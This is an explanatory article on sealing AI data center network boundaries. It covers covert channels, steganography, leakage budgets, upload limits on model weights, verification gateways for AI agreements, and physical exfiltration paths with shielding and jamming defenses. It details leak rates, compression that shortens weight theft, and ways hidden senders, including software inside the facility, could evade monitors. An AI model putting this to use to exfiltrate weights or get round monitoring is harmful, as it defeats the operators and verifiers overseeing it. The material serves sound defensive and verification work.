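# Sealing an AI Data Center's Network Boundary with Traffic Normalization and Data Diodes

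## Covert channels and the network edge of an AI facility

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings that holds thousands of specialized processors, called accelerators, that companies use to train and run AI models. It exchanges data with the outside world over a few fiber-optic links. Sealing the network boundary means controlling those links so that only permitted information leaves. Two of the main tools are traffic normalization, which rewrites passing data into one standard form, and the data diode, a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction.

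An ordinary firewall permits or refuses connections, but it does not stop a permitted connection from carrying hidden information. The sender can encode that information in details that nobody reads, such as a spare field in an address or the exact time a message is sent. Computer scientists have studied such leaks since the early 1970s, and most of their terminology predates AI data centers by decades.

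### Covert channels, steganography and side channels

The term "covert channel" comes from Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. Lampson imagined a customer who runs another person's program on confidential data and wants to stop the program from passing the data to its owner. An obvious leak would be writing the data to a file that the owner can open. Less obviously, the program can encode a few bits of the data in the amount on the bill for its services, which the owner has to receive. It can also alternate between heavy and light use of the machine while a second program measures the machine's speed. Lampson reserved the word "covert" for channels like this last one, which are "not intended for information transfer at all".

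The term has since widened, and specialists now count two families of channel as covert, as Millen points out in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*. A storage channel uses the values of data, and a timing channel uses when, or in what order, things happen. Suppose that a clerk may post letters only after a supervisor has read them. The clerk and a friend outside could create a storage channel by agreeing that a crooked stamp means yes and a straight one means no. They could instead create a timing channel by agreeing that a letter posted on Tuesday means yes and one posted on Monday means no, and the supervisor could not detect the message by examining the letter. Either way, each letter carries one hidden bit, the information in a single yes-or-no choice.

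Computer networks send data in packets. Each packet has a header, which holds addresses and control fields, and a payload, which is the content it delivers. *Covert Channels over Network Traffic* (Prendergast, 2017), a survey for the Australian defense department, follows Girling's 1987 distinction between storage channels, which exploit the fields of the network protocol, and timing channels, which exploit the delays between packets. The two categories can overlap. Millen recalls a channel based on the position of a disk drive's arm that experts could describe as either kind.

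Millen also recalls that he first met the problem just after proving mathematically that an experimental operating system obeyed a standard set of rules against passing secrets to less trusted programs. Its designer explained that a program handling secrets could use up the disk quota, and a less trusted program could notice that the disk was full. The proof was correct, but it covered only the paths that the rules described, and these did not include the disk quota.

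Whether a data flow counts as a leak also depends on the security policy in force. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) compares five definitions of a covert channel and presents the fifth as consistent with the US Defense Department's official definition. Under the official definition, a channel is covert if it lets a program transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. A company might therefore treat a log of its processors' temperatures as routine, while an inspector might treat the same log as a possible place to hide data.

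Steganography means hiding a message inside content that looks ordinary. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, contrast it with cryptography, which conceals what a message means but not that it exists. In their oldest example, from Herodotus, the Greeks learned of Xerxes' plans from a text written under the wax of a writing tablet. In Millen's account, the parties to a covert channel are not permitted to communicate, whereas the parties to steganography may discuss certain subjects and hide forbidden information in that discussion. An AI model's answer to a customer is permitted communication, so a message hidden in its choice of words is steganography.

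A side channel, in the strict sense, has no deliberate sender. A machine's power draw or fan noise may reveal what it is computing although nobody meant it to. Some writers use the term more loosely. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), for example, applies it to deliberate signals in the timing or the physical properties of light in a fiber. The strict sense is worth keeping because a deliberate sender is much harder to stop than an accidental leak. Lampson observed that such a sender can use coding techniques from information theory to get a message through reliably, however faint the effect, provided it is not zero, so adding noise slows the sender but does not stop the message.

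### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons introduced the standard example of covert communication. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. All their messages pass through the warden, Willie, who will put them in solitary confinement if he finds anything encrypted, so they must hide their plan inside messages that look innocent. Anderson and Petitcolas add an assumption from cryptography, that Willie knows the hiding technique and the prisoners' only advantage is a secret key they share.

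According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States considered a scheme in 1978 that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed digital signatures that the Soviet side could check and the American side could not forge. Simmons found that the signatures could carry hidden information, at first only a couple of bits. Even a small channel is a concern, since ten bits can identify any one of 1,000 silos. By 1998, the most popular signature schemes could conceal perhaps a couple of hundred bits.

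A passive warden only reads messages, while an active warden also changes them. Anderson and Petitcolas describe postal censors who deleted the X's that lovers put in letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments, and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wired back to ask which it was. Active wardens are attractive because they do not need to know whether a message contains a code, or what the code is. Replacing the wording with another of the same meaning removes any signal the original wording carried. But a warden can rewrite only what does not matter to the honest user, and somebody has to decide what that is.

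Several devices apply these ideas to networks:

- A traffic normalizer sits in the path of the traffic and rewrites each packet into a standard form, so that spare header fields no longer carry anything the sender chose. The steganography literature calls it an active warden.
- A re-timing device holds packets in a buffer and releases them on a schedule that the sender cannot influence.
- A data diode carries data one way only, so that a facility can, for example, receive files without having any return path on that link.
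- A cross-domain guard checks and filters data that passes between networks of different sensitivity, and blocks what the rules forbid.

The first two devices apply a principle Lampson called masking, which requires that the customer, not the confined program, determine everything that enters the channel. Lampson warned that enforcing masking could be inefficient because it may require slowing the program down. He suggested limiting the channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative for anyone who could tolerate some leakage. Engineers call the leakage rate that remains after a defense the residual bandwidth, and they call the amount of leakage a defender decides to tolerate the leakage budget.

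### What crosses the edge of an AI data center

Network engineers call traffic between a data center and the outside world north-south traffic, and traffic among the machines inside it east-west traffic. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, April 2026), a note on monitoring AI facilities, identifies the few fiber uplinks that leave the building as the natural inspection point. An inspector there can ignore the networks beyond that point, however complicated they are.

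The links carry users' prompts, uploaded files, training scripts and job-scheduling instructions into the facility, and models' answers, logs and diagnostics out of it. Administrators' remote sessions run in both directions. A sender can hide much more data in some kinds of traffic than in others. Prompts are free-form text, and Cankaya and colleagues treat hidden messages in them as something the gateway cannot prevent. An inspector can, in principle, check a model's answer by replay verification, which means running the same model again on the recorded input and comparing the results. Replies to an administrator's commands are often predictable in the same way. Nobody can recompute processor temperatures, fan speeds or very precise timestamps afterwards, so whoever reports them has some freedom to choose the digits.

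An AI facility sends out a modest volume of traffic. Cankaya scaled the serving speeds published by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to a standard block of 256 accelerators, which gives about 385,000 output tokens per second (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each token takes roughly 250 bytes to send, nearly all of it the text wrapper around the token, so a block sends about 96 megabytes, or 0.77 gigabits, per second. A facility with 200,000 accelerators has just under 800 such blocks and sends around 600 gigabits per second. This estimate assumes the facility only answers requests, and Cankaya had no data on what real edge traffic consists of. Cankaya therefore also priced the monitoring equipment for a hundred times as much traffic, and it still came to about 0.01% of the cost of the data center.

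East-west traffic is much heavier. During training and large-scale use, the accelerators constantly exchange intermediate results to work as one machine. The same note describes a single block with 256 fibers for this purpose, each with a capacity of 400 gigabits per second. Their total capacity of about 100 terabits per second is more than 100,000 times the block's estimated traffic with the outside world. The exchange is also very sensitive to delay. A user who waits 10 to 100 milliseconds for each token will not notice a small pause at the edge, but the same pause between two accelerators would seriously disrupt their calculation. Cankaya consequently expects inspectors to take only random samples of the traffic among accelerators. They may not see some of it at all, because in the densest racks it runs over copper cables that are hard to tap.

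Concentrating on the edge makes sense because a computation's instructions have to come in from outside and its results are of little use until they get out. Inside the facility, even a large computation can run within a group of machines without crossing any monitored link.

Where the gateway should stand depends on where traffic is decrypted. If the payload is still encrypted, a normalizer can clean the unencrypted headers and control the timing, but it cannot judge the content. In Cankaya's note, the provider removes the encryption that protects users' connections before the traffic reaches the building, so what arrives is often readable. Cankaya and colleagues instead describe traffic that arrives encrypted and is decrypted just inside, and they put their gateway behind the decryption point. Practice probably varies between companies.

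### Guarding weights and checking an agreement

Two parties may want to seal this edge. One is the operator, who fears theft. The most valuable thing in the building is usually a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, described them as the crown jewels of an AI developer's work. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the RAND study by Irregular, a company that took part in it, there are 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, and the attackers range from opportunistic criminals to nation-states. The sender on a covert channel may be an intruder, a disloyal employee, or software running inside the facility.

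Such a sender has a difficult job. According to Millen, a planted program has to find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it over a long period without setting off an alarm, while an accomplice listens. The size of model weights also helps the operator, because a thief held to a low data rate needs a long time to remove them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had put preliminary limits on the rate at which data can flow out of the environments that hold its weights. Limiting the rate protects other secrets much less. Some of the know-how behind AI systems fits into a brief conversation, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), and a slow channel is enough to leak that much.

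The other party is an outside inspector, who treats the operator as the suspect. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, studies agreements in which states accept limits on AI and check on each other. It calls the party trying to show its compliance the prover and the party examining the evidence the verifier, and a state may be both at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the verifier's task into confirming that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. A sealed edge helps mainly with the second. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway is meant to stop the prover from getting the results of a secret computation out, though they acknowledge that it does not directly prevent the computation itself.

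| | Guarding weights | Checking an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the hidden sender | An intruder, insider or hostile program with a foothold in the operator's systems | The operator, who runs every machine inside |
| Who controls the receiver | The thief or an accomplice | The operator or an ally |
| Who controls the gateway | The operator alone | Neither side alone, since each must be able to check it |
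| What must not get out | Weights and other secrets | Results of undeclared work, and the operator's secrets by way of the verifier's equipment |

An operator who fears theft has an incentive to redesign the facility to suit the gateway by switching off unneeded services, shortening the logs and fixing the format of everything else. A prover who intends to cheat has the opposite incentive, and can justify a diagnostic system that sends a lot of data as a business necessity. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* considers a worst case in which the prover is a government acting together with all its domestic companies, and can rehearse an evasion on a replica of the monitoring equipment. But such a prover still wants to look compliant, and a single detection may be enough to expose it.

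The two cases also differ in who can control the gateway. An operator guarding weights can buy one, configure it and trust it as far as they trust their own staff. A verifier cannot accept a gateway that the prover controls, because the prover could let its own messages through. If the verifier controlled it instead, the prover would object that a rival had access to all the facility's traffic and a connection out, and so was well placed to run a covert channel of its own. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want the verifier to receive only hashes, short fingerprints from which nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data, and want the prover to be able to inspect every bit that their proposed Secure Gateway Device sends to the verifier.

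## Deciding how much leakage is tolerable

Every defense at the network boundary leaves some bandwidth for leaks, so a defender needs a leakage budget before choosing equipment. The time a secret takes to leak equals its size divided by the leak rate.

A model whose weights fill one terabyte (TB) contains 8 trillion bits, far more than a 256-bit encryption key or the answer to a yes-or-no question, which is one bit.

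| Leak rate | 1 TB of weights | 256-bit key | Yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit/s | About 250,000 years | About 4 minutes | 1 second |
| 1 kbit/s | About 250 years | A quarter of a second | 1 millisecond |
| 40 Mbit/s | 2.3 days | 6 microseconds | 25 nanoseconds |
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 3 nanoseconds | 10 picoseconds |

The last row is the full speed of one 100-gigabit link, a typical size at the edge of a data center according to Cankaya and colleagues.

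At 1 kbit/s, a thief would need about 250 years to copy the weights but could copy the key almost immediately. The defender therefore has to decide which secret to protect and for how long. The leakage budget is the secret's size divided by that time. For example, to prevent 1 TB from being copied in full within a year, the leak rate must stay below about 250 kbit/s. This limit applies to all hidden channels combined, because a sender can split a file among them.

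### An example facility

Suppose a facility has 200,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI accelerator), and each produces 2,000 output tokens per second for outside customers, for a total of 400 million tokens per second. Chatbot services usually stream their answers, sending each token as soon as it is ready, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the text wrapper around each token takes about 200 bytes. The outbound traffic would then be 80 gigabytes, or 640 gigabits, per second. Cankaya separately estimated about 600 gigabits per second for a facility of the same size.

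A token takes up far less space without its wrapper. Each token is one entry in a fixed vocabulary, so its number in that list identifies it. For a vocabulary of about 100,000 entries, that number takes about 17 bits, which *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) uses as an upper bound. Compression can reduce this further because some tokens are much more likely than others. A small experiment in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* got below 1 bit per token, and the post suggests 0.1 bits as an optimistic possibility.

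| Form in which tokens leave | Bits per token | Outbound traffic | Time to send 1 TB at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streamed in text wrappers | 1,600 | 640 Gbit/s | 12.5 seconds |
| Bare token numbers | 17 | 6.8 Gbit/s | 20 minutes |
| Compressed | 1 | 400 Mbit/s | 5.6 hours |
| Compressed, optimistic case | 0.1 | 40 Mbit/s | 2.3 days |

The example is demanding because every GPU serves customers around the clock. At two bytes per token, the facility would send 69 TB of text a day. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post that accompanies the paper by Rinberg and colleagues, gives a rough guess of 1 TB a day for all of OpenAI. A commenter on the post extrapolated from Google's traffic to get 1 to 10 TB a day for each data center. However, the assumed speed per GPU is not extreme. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts the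 upper range for DeepSeek-R1, a large model, at around 10,000 tokens per second on existing hardware.

A link big enough for this facility's customers can also carry a 1 TB model out in seconds, so even a tiny hidden share of the traffic is a problem. If each token travels in its own packet, a sender who hides one bit in each packet leaks 400 Mbit/s, enough to send out all the weights in under six hours. To meet a budget of 1 kbit/s, the defenses would have to limit the sender to one hidden bit per 400,000 packets.

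### Thresholds in government and industry standards

The best-known official numbers come from the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers, first published in 1983. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes a channel faster than 100 bits per second as "high" bandwidth, because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device could print it. The department considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also wanted systems to be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second.

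These were compromises between secrecy and speed. Some slow channels were so deeply embedded in a computer's design that removing them would have been very expensive, and slowing a channel often slowed honest users too. The comparison with terminals is also out of date. One GPU in the example facility puts out 34 kbit/s of bare token numbers, so the same reasoning today could justify a threshold hundreds of times higher, although a leaked key is no less harmful than it was in 1983.

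The National Computer Security Center conceded in its 1993 guide that no specific policy justified the values of 0.1 and 1 bit per second. It argued that the limits should come from an analysis of the threat. For example, suppose a system holds 10,000 satellite images of farmland and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. A spy could extract at most 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and would probably show up in the audit records before getting much further. The Center considered that channel tolerable. But suppose another system generates 64-bit keys that stay in use for an eight-hour session. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, leaving the thief most of the session to use it. For that system the Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, five million times lower than the rate it tolerated for the images, so that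 leaking a key would take longer than the session.

Current US guidance lets each organization set its own limit on leakage. *SC-31*, a control in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) security catalog SP 800-53, requires organizations that adopt it to look for covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. An optional enhancement requires them to reduce that bandwidth to "organization-defined values". NIST does not include SC-31 in its low, moderate or high baseline, the standard sets of controls for systems of differing sensitivity, so an organization has to choose to adopt it.

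*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a nonprofit task force, addresses AI weights most directly. Security Level 5, a term from RAND's 2024 study of weight security, means protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. The draft places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks inside a larger network with no outside connections. Hardware must cap the rate at which data leaves an enclave, so that the weights stay inside even if nobody notices an attempt to steal them. Data too large to send under the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. The draft leaves each organization to calculate the cap from the size of its model and the threat it faces.

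Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap depends on the protected models being much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Where that is false, they call for other controls. It is far from true of the example facility, which has 200,000 GPUs. A cap of 250 kbit/s, which keeps 1 TB inside for a year, can carry the bare tokens of about seven GPUs, or about 125 if the tokens are compressed to 1 bit each.

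The assumption is more plausible for the draft's primary use case, a laboratory whose AI systems do most of its research internally, because most of the output never has to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside and sending out only what people need, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. Systems that need large volumes of data can move into the enclave. The drawback is that training spread over several sites may prove infeasible if its machines have to exchange updates on physical media, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge.

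### Upload limits at AI laboratories

Ryan Greenblatt described using the size of the weights to make them harder to steal in the 2024 Redwood Research post, which predates the draft. An inner data center would hold the strong model, and an outer one would serve customers. Both would also hold a weaker model whose theft would matter less. Because the weaker model can predict much of what the strong one writes, the inner center can send a heavily compressed answer for the outer center to reconstruct. Greenblatt also wanted cables that physically could not exceed a limited data rate, in case the monitoring failed.

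Greenblatt tested the idea on a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights. If the model wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, and each token compressed to 0.1 bits, the total upload would be 10 TB, a tenth of the weights. Greenblatt gave the scheme about a 25% chance of relatively cheaply forcing thieves to break in physically, and a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defense.

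Both sides of that comparison now look less favorable. The example facility would generate all 8 billion books in 23 days, and the commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that current models are 1 to 10 TB, far less than 100 TB. Greenblatt had warned that more efficient algorithms could considerably shrink the weights, and that the ratio of output to model size was the main uncertainty.

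Anthropic has since put the idea into practice. The outbound limits it announced in May 2025 belong to its ASL-3 protections, a package of safeguards for its more capable models. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates how much time such a limit might buy a laboratory that has a 1 TB model and sends out 1 TB of text a day:

- Without compression, the limit has to allow 1 TB a day, so the weights could leave in one day.
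- Standard compression with a language model extends this to about 5 days, and compression tuned to the subject of the text to about 10.
- Asking the model to rewrite its answers more briefly gives about 20 days, based on tests with mathematics and coding problems.
- An experimental method, in which a small model improves its own answer by putting yes-or-no questions to a large one, would give about 250 days if it worked every time. It does not yet.

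These worst cases assume the thief takes over the whole outbound allowance, which would cut off every paying customer, and somebody would notice. As the commenter points out, how much a thief can take without being noticed depends on how much spare capacity the operator leaves for busy periods, while how much a more blatant thief can take depends on how quickly staff respond. A thief might instead hide data in genuine answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) bounds this leak by checking the outputs against the model.

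The limit protects small models less. Many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA, which may be the only secret part. A 100-megabyte LoRA could leak in 2.4 hours under a limit of 1 gigabyte a day.

A thief can also compress the weights further than an operator can, because a model that serves customers has to run quickly, while a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports shrinking a 1.5-billion-parameter model by a factor of 16, with a loss of 1.6% in accuracy on a standard knowledge test. It also suggests that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink by a factor of 160, but that figure is much less certain because it is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on how well a restored model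 performed.

Compressing a model by a given factor shortens the time needed to leak it as much as raising the leak rate by that factor would. At 40 Mbit/s, a 1 TB model takes 2.3 days to leak in full, three and a half hours after 16-fold compression, and about half an hour after 100-fold compression. At 1 kbit/s, leaking it would take two and a half years even after 100-fold compression.

Compression also reduces the chance of catching the thief. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability *p* of detection each day, so a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1%, a theft that takes 100 days succeeds 37% of the time. Compressing the data 16-fold shortens the theft to about six days and raises its chance of success to 94%. The daily probability is unlikely to be constant in practice, but a slower leak still gives the defender more chances to find it.

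A prudent leakage budget is therefore based on the model's compressed size. If the defender allows for 100-fold compression and wants to keep a 1 TB model from leaking out in full within a year, total leakage must stay below about 2.5 kbit/s.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, reaches a similar range by considering cost. It argues that tolerating a few kilobits per second makes defenses far cheaper than trying to stop all leakage, with materials costing an estimated 1% or less of the price of the monitored machines. At 5 kbit/s, a 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take more than three years to leak. Compression of the kind Brown and colleagues studied would shorten that time, and a factor of 16 would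 reduce it to less than three months. A few kilobits per second is therefore a reasonable limit for the largest models but gives weaker protection to smaller ones.

### Bandwidth limits between machines

Inspectors could also limit bandwidth inside a facility to stop groups of machines from training a large model together. In training, each copy of the model computes corrections to its weights, called gradients, and exchanges them with the other copies. Copies that only answer customers need to exchange little data. For DeepSeek-R1, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that training needs on the order of 100 gigabytes per second between groups of machines, while a group of 72 GPUs answering customers needs about 1.4 megabytes per second.

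In tests on two machines with two GPUs each, ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to looking suspicious, with peaks of 700 kilobytes per second. The researchers propose an alarm threshold of 1 to 10 megabits per second. They found that a hard limit of 1 megabyte (8 megabits) per second would keep the forbidden training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

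Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried a training method called DiLoCo, in which the machines work separately and only occasionally compare results. It cut the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The exchanges still came in bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second, which the alarm caught.

The prototype has large gaps. Its monitoring software runs on the prover's own machines, so the prover could easily falsify the readings. Loading a model onto the machines exceeds the limit even when the work is legitimate. Future training methods may need less communication, and it is unclear whether the limit would stop some existing ones. Reinforcement learning, for example, consists largely of generating text and scoring it, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test it. The limit also does not affect training that fits within one group of machines.

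An internal bandwidth limit also cannot replace an outbound one. An 8 Mbit/s limit is effective against training because gradients have to cross the link repeatedly, but a thief needs to copy the weights only once, and a 1 TB model could cross in under twelve days.

### Secrets that fit inside any budget

The main objection to leakage budgets is that some of the most harmful information is tiny. RAND notes that a few lines of code can convey some of the insights behind AI systems. A thousand characters of code, at 8 bits each, would leak in 8 seconds at 1 kbit/s and in a little over two hours at the Orange Book's "acceptable" 1 bit/s.

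Written results are not much harder to leak. At MIRI's 5 kbit/s, a sender could send out about 300 bare tokens per second, or 25 million a day. That is more than enough for a secret project that runs entirely inside the facility and needs to send out only its conclusions. Even 1 bit per second carries about 5,000 tokens a day, enough for a detailed report. MIRI is right, though, that 5 kbit/s is useless for ordinary training across several sites, and it calls the rate borderline useless for splitting a model's work between hidden machines.

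Rinberg and colleagues offer evidence that a few bits can be useful. In their experiments, a small model attempted a problem, received a larger model's yes-or-no answers to ten questions about the attempt, and tried again. Exactly ten bits therefore passed between the two models. On easier tests, the small model then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had first failed but a stronger model had solved. On harder tests, it solved 7% to 38% of such problems.

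The small model did nearly as well on several of the tests when it answered its own questions, so most of that improvement did not come from the ten bits. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, it recovered 6.5% of the problems alone and 7.9% with the larger model's answers. On a set of mathematics competition problems, the larger model's answers made it slightly worse. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ten bits can carry much expertise. But ten bits can be very useful to a receiver who already knows which question they answer, such as which of a thousand candidate designs passed a secret test.

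Detection works best against leaks of large secrets, which take longer and so are more likely to be noticed. It is less reliable for small secrets, as the National Computer Security Center pointed out about 64-bit keys, which could leak before anyone had looked at the audit records.

An operator guarding their own secrets can also replace keys faster than the residual channel can leak them. Another option is to keep keys where the suspect software cannot read them, and so cannot leak them, as Thiergart and colleagues require for accelerators that handle protected weights. For research insights, RAND recommends compartmentalization, which limits how many places and people hold the complete idea.

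An inspector checking an agreement cannot rely on these remedies, because the suspected prover owns the secret and wants to send it. With a leakage budget of a few kilobits per second, the prover would need a very long time to send out a large model it had trained in secret, but it could still learn whether a secret experiment had worked. If an agreement has to prevent that too, the inspector needs to detect the experiment itself.

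## Closing every path except the monitored links

A gateway can limit only the traffic that passes through it, so the fastest exit largely determines how much a facility can leak. Suppose a gateway holds the monitored links to 1 kbit/s, so that a 1 TB model would take 250 years to leak, but someone has left a 1-gigabit maintenance port connected to an outside line. The model could then leak through that port in just over two hours.

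Gateway designers mostly leave it to others to close the unmonitored paths. Cankaya and colleagues assume that physical monitoring forces all traffic through their device, and they do not try to work out how to find secret transmitters. Baker and colleagues state that a verifier relying on network taps must also verify that no significant amount of data moves by other routes.

### Listing what crosses the perimeter

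The defender starts by listing everything that crosses the facility's boundary, including every data fiber, power cable, pipe, duct, radio signal and person. Some connections are easy to miss because people don't think of them as part of the main network. For example, most servers have a separate port that lets administrators restart them remotely, and cooling and power systems often have their own lines to the companies that maintain them. The defender can then remove each item, filter it so that only the power, water or air gets through, or monitor it. Removal is the most reliable choice because it needs no upkeep.

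Builders of secure government rooms already work this way. *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, the US specification for rooms where staff handle sensitive intelligence, calls for as few openings in the perimeter walls as possible. Electricity should enter at a single point, and pipes and cables that serve other parts of the building may not cross the room without special approval. Where metal passes through the wall, the builder may have to ground it or insert a non-conductive section. Builders must also fill and cap empty conduits meant for future cables. According to *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*, a note from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, the current version still applied in 2026, but a revision is on its way.

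Thiergart and colleagues apply these rules to AI data centers. Their draft calls for a continuous enclosure with radio shielding and conditioned power, and it bans wireless devices. It also covers people as a possible path for data. Everyone enters through a pair of interlocking doors, two cleared staff must be present at all times, and anyone without clearance needs an escort. This strictness is reasonable because a leakage budget of 2.5 kbit/s amounts to about 10 gigabytes a year, which one person could carry out on a memory stick.

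Physical paths can also be fast. A survey that MIRI published in May 2026 collects the rates that researchers have achieved or that MIRI considers possible:

| Path | Rate | Defense in MIRI's example design |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden or misused optical fiber | Megabits per second | Inspect for undeclared fiber, and let no light from the prover's equipment leave |
| Vibration in solids | 17 Mbit/s through 6 cm of steel | Air gaps between racks, vibration-absorbing mounts |
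| Sound in cooling water | 4 Mbit/s through layers of steel and water | A break in the water column |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kbit/s (estimate) | Grounding |
| Power cables | Several Mbit/s with added hardware, 1 kbit/s with software alone | Filters and added noise |
| Ultrasound in air | 800 kbit/s at 0.7 m, 180 kbit/s at 6 m | Metal panels, bent ducts, sensors |
| Radio from ordinary memory chips | 300 kbit/s at close range, 100 kbit/s through 15 cm of concrete | Metal enclosure, jamming, sensors |
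| Magnetic fields | 40 bit/s at 1.5 m through a metal cage | None |

Most of these figures come from short-range laboratory tests, many with purpose-built equipment, so they do not show how much a working data center leaks. If time were short, MIRI would first close the paths that need no hidden hardware, mainly radio and power cables. It leaves magnetic fields unblocked because physics limits them to low data rates. That is sensible when the secret is a large model, but a 256-bit key would leak in about six seconds at 40 bit/s.

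### How shielding, noise and sensors limit a channel

The machines need power, water and air, so the defender cannot remove every path. For the paths that remain, the Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which anyone can send data reliably through noise:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *C* is the maximum rate in bits per second, and *B* is the width in hertz of the frequency range the sender can use. *S* and *N* are the signal power and noise power at the receiver. When *S* and *N* are equal, the channel can carry one bit per second for each hertz, so a band 1 gigahertz (GHz) wide can carry 1 Gbit/s. Better coding cannot beat this limit, so it is useful against an adversary whose skills are unknown. The noise must be unpredictable, because a receiver who can predict it can subtract it.

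Engineers express the ratio *S*/*N* in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. MIRI calculates that limiting a 1 GHz band to about 1 kbit/s requires a ratio of −62 dB, so the noise is about 1.6 million times stronger than the signal. The formula gives 10⁹ × log₂(1 + 1/1,600,000), or about 900 bits per second. A ratio of −22 dB would still allow about 10 Mbit/s.

The first few decibels of attenuation achieve little. If a signal is 1,000 times stronger than the noise, weakening it tenfold reduces the maximum data rate by only a third. Once the signal is far below the noise, weakening it tenfold cuts the rate tenfold.

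Shielding lowers *S* and jamming raises *N*. Sensors also lower *S*, because a sender who wants to stay hidden has to transmit at lower power. These effects multiply. Suppose a hidden transmitter sends one milliwatt toward a receiver in a neighboring group of racks, and ignore losses over distance. To lower *S*/*N* to −62 dB by jamming alone, a jammer would need to deliver 1.6 kilowatts to the receiver. If metal walls weaken the signal by 40 dB, 0.16 watts is enough. If sensors would also catch any transmitter stronger than a microwatt, the jammer needs to deliver only 0.16 milliwatts.

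Jamming could also drown out the verifier's own sensors, but because the verifier controls the jammer, it can pause the noise for moments too short for the sender to exploit. It can also give a sensor a copy of the noise to subtract, a technique that has reduced noise by 39 dB in ordinary radios. If 0.16 watts of noise also filled the sender's enclosure, a sensor there could subtract enough of it to leave the one-milliwatt signal about 50 times stronger than the remaining noise. The intended receiver, behind the walls and without the copy, would still have a signal-to-noise ratio of −62 dB.

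The result depends on where the jammer is. MIRI's formula reduces the signal by the shielding but counts the noise at full strength, which is correct for a receiver in a neighboring enclosure with its own jammer. For a receiver outside all the enclosures, the walls weaken the jammer's noise as much as the signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio does not improve. Natural noise is too faint to prevent communication. A perfect receiver that collected everything escaping from a one-milliwatt transmitter behind 100 dB of shielding could still, in theory, receive up to about 36 Mbit/s over a 1 GHz band. Distance weakens the signal further, which is a good reason to guard the land around the building, but a verifier would probably also want noise or sensors outside the enclosures.

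### MIRI's layered design

MIRI based its example design on a three-week study of published research and did not build or test the design. The study assumes what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a prover who will exploit any gap that carries little risk of detection but who loses if caught even once. In ordinary security, the defender has to stop every attempt because the attacker needs only one success. Against a covert adversary, the defender can keep adding imperfect layers, since each one makes cheating riskier. MIRI suggests telling the prover that the sensors exceed a certain sensitivity without revealing by how much, though a prover may not accept equipment whose abilities are secret.

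This assumption suits an agreement between states better than it suits theft. A spy who has already copied the weights has succeeded, even if guards find the transmitter the next day. Even in an agreement, detection deters the prover only if the other parties believe the evidence and act on it.

The design encloses each group of eight 72-GPU racks in thin sheet metal. Cables, water and air pass through conduits with at least two right-angle bends. Jammers and antennas point at the racks, and sheet metal also separates the racks from each other. The cooling water falls through open air inside a transparent tank, which interrupts sound waves and would expose a cable hidden in the pipe. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if anyone drills up from below. Guards, cameras and unannounced inspections protect all of this from tampering.

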